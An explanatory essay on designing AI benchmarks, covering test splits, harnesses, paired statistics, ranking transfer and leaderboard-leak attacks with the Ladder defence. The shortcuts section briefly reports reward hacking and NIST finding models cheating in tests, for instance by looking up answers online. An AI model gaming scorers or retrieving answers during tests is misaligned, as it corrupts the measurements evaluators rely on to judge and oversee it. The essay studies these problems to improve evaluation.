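# Designing AI benchmarks: fixed tests, single scores and the shortcuts they invite

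## What a benchmark consists of and what its designer chooses

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) consists of a task, a set of test items, a rule that turns performance into a number, and the conditions for running the test. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. The philosopher Müller (2019), in *Measuring progress in robotics*, traces the word to land surveying, where a benchmark was a mark at a known altitude on a building or a rock. Surveyors measured other heights from it and measured back to it to catch errors.

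Computing borrowed the word "benchmark" for programs that buyers ran on several machines to see which one suited them. Benchmarking took hold in AI in the 1980s, when funders had grown wary of a field that promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, enlisted the national standards institute to build shared collections of recorded speech and graded his programme on how well systems recognised it. *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, quotes Kenneth Church as saying that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

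Benchmark results now matter commercially as well as for research funding. Heads of technology companies recite scores to shareholders, as Moritz Hardt observes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption. A designer therefore has to build a test that keeps measuring what it is meant to measure while people with money at stake try to raise the scores.

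### The parts of a benchmark

MNIST, which Burges, Cortes and LeCun introduced in 1998, is simple enough to illustrate each part of a benchmark. Its target ability, or what it is supposed to measure, is reading handwritten digits. Each item is a 28-by-28-pixel image paired with the correct digit. The most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

The score means little without that split. Developers can use the training images however they like, but they must keep the test images out of training, because a program that had stored those 10,000 images could return the right digits without being able to read new ones. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025), a scheme for describing benchmarks in the sciences, requires a standard split with no overlap. The split includes a third portion, the validation set, which developers can use to tune a system before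 the test.

A poor choice of items can make a benchmark's scores misleading. MNIST's digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had collected the training set from Census Bureau employees and the test set from high school students. A low test score might have reflected only the difference in handwriting between the two groups, so MNIST mixes digits from both groups in its own training and test sets.

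The scorer determines whether each answer is correct, and for MNIST a few lines of code can do this by comparing the program's digit with the label. The metric summarizes the scorer's output as a result, here the percentage of test images that the program misreads. A leaderboard lists the results of different programs together. LeCun kept one on his personal website, and in February 1999 it listed a simple linear classifier at 12.0 percent, or 1,200 wrong digits. The best entry was at 0.7 percent and two others were at 0.8, a difference of ten images. By the usual formula for sampling error, each of those percentages is uncertain by almost 0.1 points, so a new set of 10,000 digits might well have reversed the order.

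The harness is the software that gives a system its inputs, tools and budget during the test. MNIST needs almost no harness, but even there, straightening slanted digits beforehand cut the linear classifier's error from 12.0 to 8.4 percent. A language model needs a much more elaborate one, and somebody has to decide how to phrase the question, whether the model may search the web or run code, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts scores 50 percent if the metric averages over attempts, and about 97 percent if one success in five attempts is enough.

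Public testing bodies have begun to standardise these decisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, set out guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends scoring every model in a comparison by the same rules, but it lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find the most that each model can do. Open-ended answers are harder to score. SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, uses automated tests of the code, while essays need human graders or a second language model with a marking scheme. The guidance tells evaluators to check the second model's scores against human ones on a sample. It also warns that designers who want to automate scoring can drift towards testing abilities that are easy for machines to score, and away from the one they set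 out to measure. NIST, the US standards institute, adds that a scoring function has to resist gaming by the models under test.

None of these parts is a benchmark by itself. *Sionna Bench* (2026), a paper on tests for wireless communications, points out that ImageNet, often called a benchmark, was both a huge collection of labelled photographs and a competition, which supplied the comparison and the performance measure. One set of items can also serve several benchmarks. In an example from the MLCommons scheme, a single dataset is used in one contest for the highest accuracy and another for hardware speed among systems that reach a minimum accuracy. The definition in Raji and colleagues' *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires that a community of researchers has adopted the combination of parts as its shared way of comparing methods.

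### Two separate choices

After choosing which ability to measure, a benchmark designer must decide how to test it. In a fixed test, every system gets the same items under the same conditions on every run, as with MNIST's 10,000 test images. In a head-to-head test, a system earns its score by beating other systems, so the score depends on which opponents it has. The designer decides separately whether to publish one number or several.

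Fixed tests and head-to-head tests both exist in narrow and broad forms. In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Guillaume Avrin describes fixed tests in robot trials at the French metrology laboratory LNE. They report separately on single functions, such as locating oneself, and on whole tasks, such as finding and fetching an object. He wants both, because a task score does not show which component held the robot back, and good components do not guarantee a robot that works. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a head-to-head test that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that it has domain-specific leaderboards as well as a full ranking.

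| | One number | Several numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | MNIST: percentage of test digits misread | LNE robot trials: separate results for functions and for whole tasks |
| Head-to-head test | Robot soccer or a chess match: games won | LMArena: a full ranking plus rankings by domain |

Whether to fix a test's items and whether to report a single score are separate choices. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI evaluation, describes the metric as usually a single number, so the typical fixed test belongs in the top left cell along with MNIST. A designer who dislikes the single number can drop it and keep the items, but publishing more numbers doesn't help if the items have gone stale.

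A benchmark that reports several numbers may have no winner. If one system is more accurate and another is faster, neither is ahead overall. The results then support only a list of the systems that no rival beats on one measure without doing worse on another, which economists call a Pareto front. Designers often combine the numbers into one ranking, but this can make a model's standing depend on which other models entered, even when every test item is fixed. This happens, for example, when a benchmark ranks models by their average place across twenty tests. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks of this kind can change the order of the top contenders, which could not happen if each model's score depended only on its own answers.

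### Javelin and football

Müller explains the difference between the two sorts of contest with a comparison from sport. Javelin throwers compete against a task and do not need to meet. Their throws can be compared across stadiums and years, so the sport has a world record. Footballers compete against an opponent and have to meet to play. Football has no world records because a 3–0 win depends on the losing side as much as on the winning one.

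Müller does not call any contest between opponents a benchmark, because researchers need the same conditions to repeat a result elsewhere, and nobody controls the opponent. Robot soccer has detailed rulebooks, for example, but the other team can still play as it likes. His definition is stricter than common usage, which counts chatbot rankings as benchmarks. Competing against a task instead of an opponent is not enough to make a contest a benchmark either. RoboCup Rescue, a contest for rescue robots, deliberately changes its conditions each time, so a result from one year can't serve as a record for the next.

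He grants that control is a matter of degree, so it seems a designer can sometimes control the opponent too. Records are impossible against an opponent that changes, but a chess program frozen at one version, on the same hardware and with the same time limit, is as much a part of the fixed conditions as the javelin is. Researchers could compare win rates against it across years.

The OECD volume adopts the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's principle that a prize should rest on absolute criteria, so that being the best entrant is not enough to win. Unlike a league table, which has a top entrant every year however good the systems are, a fixed test can show that this year's best system is worse than last year's.

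### When the score becomes the aim

Once a score matters, people optimize for it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave the best-known warning about this in 1975, when he observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

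The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes. Campbell's law, in the 1979 wording that Müller quotes, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law is broader than Goodhart's because it covers harm to the activity as well as to the number. For a benchmark, this would mean that scores stop tracking ability and that research shifts towards whatever the benchmark rewards.

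The underlying mistake is to take progress on the measure for progress towards the target, which Müller calls the "measure-target confusion". He gives an anecdote from 2012, when a senior speech-recognition researcher told him that shared benchmarks had been extremely useful to the field but had also stifled it. People built systems to suit the test and ignored what it left out, such as gestures and facial expressions. Müller concludes that better benchmarks narrow the gap between measure and target but don't eliminate the confusion, and he wants them used alongside real-life trials and expert judgement.

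Both laws give a designer good reason to look for damage in a benchmark, but neither shows how much there is. Hardt accepts that competition invites gaming, yet he points out that ImageNet supported model improvements for nearly a decade under fierce competition, and that the ranking of models on it largely carried over to other datasets even though the accuracy figures did not.

### Four ways a score can rise without the ability

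A shortcut is a way to raise the score without the target ability. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses "benchmark gaming" for strategic actions that improve a model's leaderboard position, but some shortcuts arise by accident. The following four shortcuts each exploit a different part of the benchmark.

- Memorised items: test items, their answers or near copies end up in a system's training data, which researchers call contamination. The system can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out.
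- Regularities in the items: the way people wrote or collected the items leaves a pattern that gives the answer away, and a system learns the pattern instead of the task. The same pattern runs through the training and test items, so splitting them offers no protection.
- Flaws in the scorer: the program, model or person grading the answers accepts something that does not do the task. When a system itself uses such a flaw, in the scorer or in the test environment, the term is reward hacking.
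- Selective reporting: a developer tests many versions or settings and publishes only the best result. Part of that result is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to lie above the system's true level.

Contamination has no sharp boundaries. NIST, which has found cheating by models in its own test logs, uses "solution contamination" for any access to information that improperly reveals a solution. That includes looking up the answer online during a test, which has nothing to do with training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) divides contamination into at least five problems and finds that a private test set addresses one of them. Its categories are hard to apply, though. Two outside coders using its manual agreed only weakly, with a median score of 0.21, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

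Shortcuts also differ in how they affect comparisons between models. If every model has memorised the items to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out. Selective reporting, by contrast, favours the developers who do it most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the expected gain from reporting the best of *K* equally good versions as E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)] · σ, where σ is the typical size of the measurement noise and each *Z* is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The gain is about 0.56σ for two versions and about 1.54σ for ten. A designer can reduce σ by collecting more items or votes, and can limit *K* by capping how many versions a developer may submit.

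## Fixing the test so that results can be repeated and compared

Speech and language research adopted fixed tests because its funders had stopped trusting researchers' claims. In 1966 a US National Academy of Sciences committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" (quoted in Hirst 2013). Pierce thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit". The statistician David Donoho, drawing on a lecture by the linguist Mark Liberman, writes in a 2017 essay on fifty years of data science that Pierce objected to researchers so dazzled by theories of language, such as Noam Chomsky's, that they paid little attention to whether anything translated well. American funding for machine translation dropped to almost nothing for decades.

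Pierce was just as hard on speech recognition, and Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, traces the funding winter in speech and language to Pierce's criticisms. When Charles Wayne restarted the funding at DARPA in the mid-1980s, he proposed emphasising evaluation, an idea Church calls "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church thinks no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

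### The common task method

These programmes produced what is called the common task method. As Donoho describes it, competitors enrol to solve one shared problem, and everyone gets the same public training data with the right answers attached. A referee runs each entry on test data that no competitor has seen and reports the score automatically. The score depends on the error rate, so an elegant theory helps only if it reduces errors, and a rehearsed demonstration doesn't help.

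For speech, Wayne's programme paid for TIMIT, a set of recordings in which 630 people each read ten sentences, such as "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that." A prototype went out on CD-ROM in December 1988. Machine translation revived in a similar way. A team at IBM obtained a digital copy of the Canadian parliamentary record, in English and French, and began to make definite progress. By the late 1980s DARPA had adopted the method for translation too, with NIST producing the hidden test data and acting as referee. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because poor access to shareable data was still holding the field back.

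As Donoho reports it, Liberman's explanation of why the method worked is partly that shared data turns out to be useful for things nobody had planned, but mostly that patient work on small improvements adds up. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the progress comes from small improvements, and even a 1 percent change can be worth celebrating. If a system gets 20 percent of words wrong and its error rate falls by a tenth each year, it will get about 7 percent wrong after ten years, although no single year will improve it by more than 2 points. Without a common test, a funder could easily mistake any one of those years for a year without progress.

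Donoho goes further and calls the method, combined with a culture that cares only about predictive accuracy, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He says that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically. It is hard to test whether the method caused that success, because the fields weren't assigned to it at random. Some of the success may be due to the tasks, since clear right answers and plenty of data make a task easier for a referee to score and for an algorithm to learn.

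The Netflix Prize is a better argument for him. This contest to predict film ratings ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Researchers had proposed matrix factorization for films as early as 1998, though according to *Datasets*, people commonly credit the contest with discovering that it works for recommendations. (The technique represents each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists.) The researchers lacked evidence that it beat the methods already in use, and the contest's shared leaderboard supplied it.

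### What a fixed test makes possible

The most obvious advantage of a fixed test is that other people can check a result. Anyone with the items, the scorer and the system can run the test again, and if the items are secret, the referee can. Müller treats this repeatability as the hallmark of science and explains that robotics has had trouble achieving it because the hardware and software are often one of a kind and papers often leave out crucial settings.

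*Datasets* argues that comparison would be hopeless if each laboratory collected its own test sample by a published procedure, as laboratories do in many sciences. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure. Models tested on both sets lost as much accuracy on the new one as the field had gained in about five years. A laboratory that carefully collected its own sample could therefore look about five years behind its rivals while using the same model.

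Keeping the same items also lets researchers track a field's progress over time. A plateau in the best scores suggests that progress has stalled, and a sudden jump may indicate a breakthrough, but only if the scores come from the same test.

Scoring is also cheap because a program marks the answers, which let Wayne's researchers test themselves so often. But today's agents take many steps to finish a task, so running them on a test can cost tens of thousands of dollars even when marking the answers costs next to nothing.

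When two systems are tested on the same items, a researcher can compare them item by item, which makes small differences much easier to detect.

### A worked example of paired comparison

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. Model A gets 800 right and model B gets 820, so B leads by 2 percentage points. The items are a sample of all the questions the designer might have asked, and a different sample would have given a different lead. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation.

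If the two models had answered separate samples of 1,000 items each, the formula would be

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers and *n* is the number of items per model. Here that gives √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18)/1,000] ≈ 0.0175, or 1.75 points. The lead is only slightly larger than its standard error. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +5.4 points, so A might well be the better model.

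But both models took the same test. Suppose they disagree on just 60 items, with B alone right on 40 of them and A alone right on 20. Both are right on another 780, and both are wrong on the remaining 160. Those 940 items say nothing about which model is better. The formula for paired answers uses only the disagreements:

SE = √[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ] / *n*

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of items that only one of the models got right. With 40 and 20 this is √(60 − 0.4)/1,000 ≈ 0.0077, or 0.77 points. The lead is now about 2.6 standard errors, and the confidence interval runs from roughly +0.5 to +3.5. Put differently, a fair coin tossed 60 times splits 40–20 or more unevenly only a little over 1 percent of the time. Separate samples would need about 5,200 items per model to give the same precision.

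The gain depends on the models making similar mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 308 items, and the paired formula would give 1.75 points again. The formula also requires a record of which items each model got right, so it can't be applied to a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

*Datasets* reports that researchers rarely run the statistical tests needed to claim that one model beats another, and it cites a 2021 study arguing that many record-breaking results in language and vision would not pass them. The paired standard error measures only the uncertainty from the choice of items. It leaves out any variation in a model's answers from one run to the next, and no formula for sampling error can correct for testing two systems under different conditions.

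### What else has to stay fixed

A fair comparison requires identical items. The prompt, tools, budget, harness and scorer also have to stay the same, or the designer has to report how they differed. If the scorer is a language model, for instance, its version has to stay the same.

The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its goal and reach it, and the score compares the number of actions taken with the number human testers needed. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on the same collection of games.

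The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings. The cost at each setting ranged from about $17,000 to $50,000, and the Provider Adapter was always cheaper.

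| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings, 62.7 percent at "max" and 99.9 percent at "high". With both harnesses at "high", the gap widens to 45 points. The choice of harness also changes what a reader would conclude about reasoning effort, which seems to matter a great deal on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the Provider Adapter.

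OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model that summer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

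OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings it uses in its own products. It has an obvious interest in that advice, but ARC Prize's own runs confirm that the settings affect scores. ARC Prize argues that its Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison because the interface is minimal and the same for every provider. Both positions seem partly reasonable. Identical conditions aren't necessarily neutral, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. But if every provider brings its own harness, the score measures the model and the harness together. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each with its harness.

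Nobody should compare a score from one harness with a score from the other, but people did so almost at once. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which the technology site had itself published, of Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the newer model's lead was 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement, but two-fifths of the 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

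### Rankings carry over better than scores

A fixed test shows how systems compare on that test, but people who consult a leaderboard usually care about performance on other data. Müller holds that performance on one benchmark allows no inference to a different benchmark or context. The evidence largely supports him on absolute scores, but it gives more reason to expect rankings to carry over. Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks.

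*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) examines whether a very different dataset would have led the field to the same models. Earlier studies couldn't settle this because their test sets were too similar to ImageNet. Some distorted ImageNet's own images, and others took new images from the same photo site, with the same categories and the same kind of human labelling. These studies also retested models that had already trained on ImageNet.

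ImageNot matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but differs from it in almost everything else. Its categories are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet doesn't contain, such as "cleats" and "batter". The pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion images and captions from the web. Software picked the pictures for each category by using a language model that had never trained on ImageNet to compare captions with the noun's dictionary definition. No person checked the labels, and as a result many are wrong. To confirm that the two datasets differ, Salaudeen and Hardt trained a network to tell which one a picture came from, and it was right 97 percent of the time.

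They then took nine network designs from the ImageNet era, starting with AlexNet from 2012, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. Networks need tuning before they train well on new data, and experimenters who know the expected ranking can fool themselves by tuning until the results match it. To avoid this, Salaudeen and Hardt decided in advance which few settings they would adjust and gave every design the same tuning budget. They agreed to widen the search only if a network failed to train, and then to widen it for every network.

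The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was far lower, from about 40 percent for AlexNet to about 60 percent for the best design, compared with 57 and 85 percent on ImageNet. But their relative gains over AlexNet were nearly identical. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and a line fitted to all nine relative scores had a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. A designer might conclude that noisy labels do little harm to a benchmark meant to rank methods.

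The nine designs are milestones from about a decade of work, chosen for their influence, and many of the gaps between them are wide. Two neighbouring entries near the top of a leaderboard are harder to rank reliably than AlexNet and its successors. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, the error bars of most of the best networks overlapped. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews this literature and finds that ImageNet rankings also hold up across different ways of counting a correct answer, although comparisons finer than the order of the models depend on the metric.

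*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) provides evidence on the other side. The study trained 19 ImageNet networks further on six practical tasks to test whether the better ImageNet models also did better there. On four of the tasks (detecting eye disease, melanoma and diseased cassava leaves, and classifying satellite images), designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no gain. Among models above 70 percent on ImageNet, an extra point there went with at most about 0.05 points on these tasks. Gains were larger only on wildlife camera photographs and microscope images of proteins.

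For eye disease, at least, there was plenty of room to improve on the networks Fang and colleagues tested. The winner of a public contest on the same data had scored well above them, with the help of extra training images and other changes specific to the task. Fang and colleagues could therefore rule out that newer ImageNet designs brought no improvement there simply because the task was too easy.

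Fang and colleagues suggest that the source of the pictures could reconcile much of the evidence. An earlier study by Kornblith and others found consistent gains on twelve other datasets, all made up of pictures from the web, whereas the practical tasks used pictures taken for the task itself. ImageNot, despite its differences from ImageNet, is also a collection of web pictures. It shows that rankings can hold with new categories and bad labels, but it can't show that they hold for medical or satellite pictures.

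Researchers have also read too much into a ranking that was fair for the task tested. *Datasets* reports that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, kept pace with neural networks on handwritten digits, which was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Researchers recognised the clear superiority of neural networks only later, on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet.

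### Why language models may break the pattern

Hardt defends benchmarks, though he is surprised that they worked. Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and used it thousands of times, which should have led them to fit their models to the test. He thinks benchmarks drove real progress anyway, and that their stable rankings are the main scientific reason to value them. He also gives reasons to doubt that the rankings will stay stable.

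The most basic problem is that models no longer share the same training data. In the ImageNot experiment every network learned from the same pictures, so a difference in score reflected a difference in design. Language models learn from huge crawls of the web, and each developer uses a different one. A weaker model can therefore score higher because its training data included far more material resembling the test, even if no test item leaked. Hardt's remedy is to train every model further on the same task-specific data before the test. That seems sound for comparing the underlying models, but it needs access that outsiders often lack with commercial systems, and it measures a modified model instead of the one that people use.

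Hardt's other reasons concern how benchmarks now produce their results. Language models can attempt almost any task, so designers combine many tests into one ranking, and such rankings can shift for irrelevant reasons. Scoring is also becoming harder as models overtake the people who grade them. Using one model to judge another introduces bias, since models tend to favour themselves. Statistical methods can correct for this with a small number of human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method can at most halve the number of human labels needed, which is much less than designers hoped for when they turned to automatic judges.

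### What a fixed test leaves out

An older complaint is that a fixed test narrows research to whatever it contains. Müller's speech researcher was describing this effect in saying that shared benchmarks had both helped and stifled the field. Müller sees a parallel in psychology, where behaviourism admitted only observable data to be properly scientific, and the discipline took decades to abandon that restriction.

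The contents of well-known benchmarks partly support the complaint. In TIMIT, 70 percent of the speakers were men and 578 of the 630 were white, so a system could do well on it while working badly for other people. Early speech recognisers did have marked racial and demographic biases. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of people. The Netflix data was just a table of viewers, films and ratings, and contestants could do well without knowing anything about film. That knowledge might have mattered if the contest had stressed predictions for people with very few ratings, or required explanations.

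ImageNot answers one version of the complaint. If ImageNet's many dog classes had skewed network design towards recognising dogs, the ranking should have changed on a dataset without them, and it didn't. But the experiment compared designs only on giving a picture a single label, which was also ImageNet's task. It can't show what work researchers might have done on other problems, because no leaderboard ranked that work.

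## Deciding how long a fixed test can be used

The longer researchers use a fixed test, the more results they can compare on it, but for half a century textbooks have warned against reusing test items. *Datasets* quotes a 1973 textbook that describes repeated refinement against the same test items as "training on the testing data".

A test's answers can leak to developers through published scores, even when a referee keeps the answers secret, or to a language model through its training data. Leaks through scores have done far less damage than is theoretically possible, but leaks through training data are harder to rule out.

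### How scores give away hidden answers

Suppose a referee hides the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no items and publishes the score of every answer sheet submitted. A participant can submit a sheet, change one answer and submit it again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong, so the participant can work out the whole answer key in about 10,000 submissions.

A cleverer participant needs far fewer submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the participant submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least half, and answers each item by a majority vote among them. On yes-or-no items, the low-scoring sheets are just as useful, because flipping every answer on a sheet that is 49 percent right makes it 51 percent right.

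With 1,000 random sheets and flipping, the expected score is about 60 percent. The derivation takes three steps.

1. A random sheet gets 5,000 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50 items.
2. After flipping, every sheet is at or above half. The average distance of a bell curve from its centre is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, so the average sheet now has about 40 items more than half right. Its chance of being right on any given item is 50.4 percent.
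3. On one item, the 1,000 sheets therefore cast about 504 correct votes on average, 4 more than half. The standard deviation of that count is √1,000/2 ≈ 15.8 votes. The majority is right unless bad luck wipes out a lead of 4/15.8 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations, and the chance of that is about 40 percent.

For *k* sheets and *n* items the expected accuracy is roughly

Φ( √[ 2*k* / (π*n*) ] )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The participant has learned nothing about the subject and would score 50 percent on new items. Throwing away the bad sheets instead of flipping them gives about 57 percent.

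| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 51.3% | about 53% |
| 1,000 | about 51.6% | about 60% |
| 10,000 | about 51.9% | about 79% |

Most of the gain comes from combining the information from the scores. A participant who only picks the highest-scoring sheet gains very little, even from thousands of attempts. The formula depends on the ratio of sheets to items, so on a test with 1,000 items, only 100 sheets would be needed to reach the same 60 percent.

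Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. They used 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final answer sheet had a strongly inflated score on those 4,000 but did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when each published score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is one percentage point on a test of 10,000 items.

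### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simple scoring rule, the Ladder, to limit the leak. The referee handles each submission like this:

1. Score the submission on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

With a margin of 1 point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. Every other submission gets the same reply, from which the participant learns only that it wasn't a clear improvement. Everything the participant learns therefore fits in a short list of which submissions improved the score and what the new scores were. There are relatively few possible lists, so the scores can lead the participant to relatively few different models, and a large test set can measure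 all of those accurately.

In the random-sheet attack, 1,000 sheets would set a new record only about seven or eight times on average, even with no margin, so the participant would have a handful of slightly lucky sheets to combine instead of a thousand.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point between the published best score and the true performance of the best model submitted so far. This is enough for a leaderboard, though it is weaker than guaranteeing accurate scores for every submission, which other researchers had shown to be computationally infeasible after roughly *n*² submissions, where *n* is the number of test examples. Under ordinary scoring, leaderboard error after *k* submissions can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Under the Ladder, it grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, so even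 a thousandfold increase in submissions adds little.

The designer has to choose the Ladder's margin, but Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. This version requires a lead of one standard error in a paired comparison with the previous best. In the earlier example of models A and B, that standard error was 0.77 points, so B's 2-point lead would have appeared on the leaderboard. When they tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it changed the order of a few entries in the top ten, by amounts too small to be statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting anyway, so the trial showed only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard comes from the simulated attack.

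If the referee runs a separate Ladder for each account, a participant can get around the protection completely by opening a new account for every submission, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out. Blum and Hardt had suggested a stricter version that runs one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, so that extra accounts don't matter. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another weakness, which lets participants overfit severely when the test sample is small.

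### New test sets for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, did not use the Ladder. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on both for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested whether that tuning had produced real progress. As the last section described, every model scored lower on the paper's new test sets.

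For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the originals and had two graduate students stand in for the original labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and hired workers on the same online labour market to check them. They then ran models from across the decade on the old and new tests.

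The later models gained more on the new test items than on the old ones. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old items, the later models should have gained less on the new ones, and in the extreme case scores on the new test would have stopped rising.

| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, method predating deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
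| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, top model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

On average, each point gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new tests.

Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is at most about 1 point, too little to explain the drop. Recht and colleagues suspected instead that the new pictures were slightly harder. Each ImageNet worker had looked at a grid of pictures and selected those that belonged to a category. To show how easily a new test could turn out harder, the team built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, differing only in how often workers had selected them. When they matched the selection rates of the original ImageNet pictures,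 average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. With pictures that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, it fell by 3.2. With the ten most-selected pictures in each category, it rose by 2.1. Changing the rule for cleaning the data therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, more than the whole spread among the networks developed after AlexNet.

Even the matched set was harder than intended. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so some pictures got a high selection rate by luck and were included because of it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the selection rates again and corrected for this bias. Only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop, give or take 1.5, then remained unexplained. Overfitting or other differences between the pictures might account for some of that remainder.

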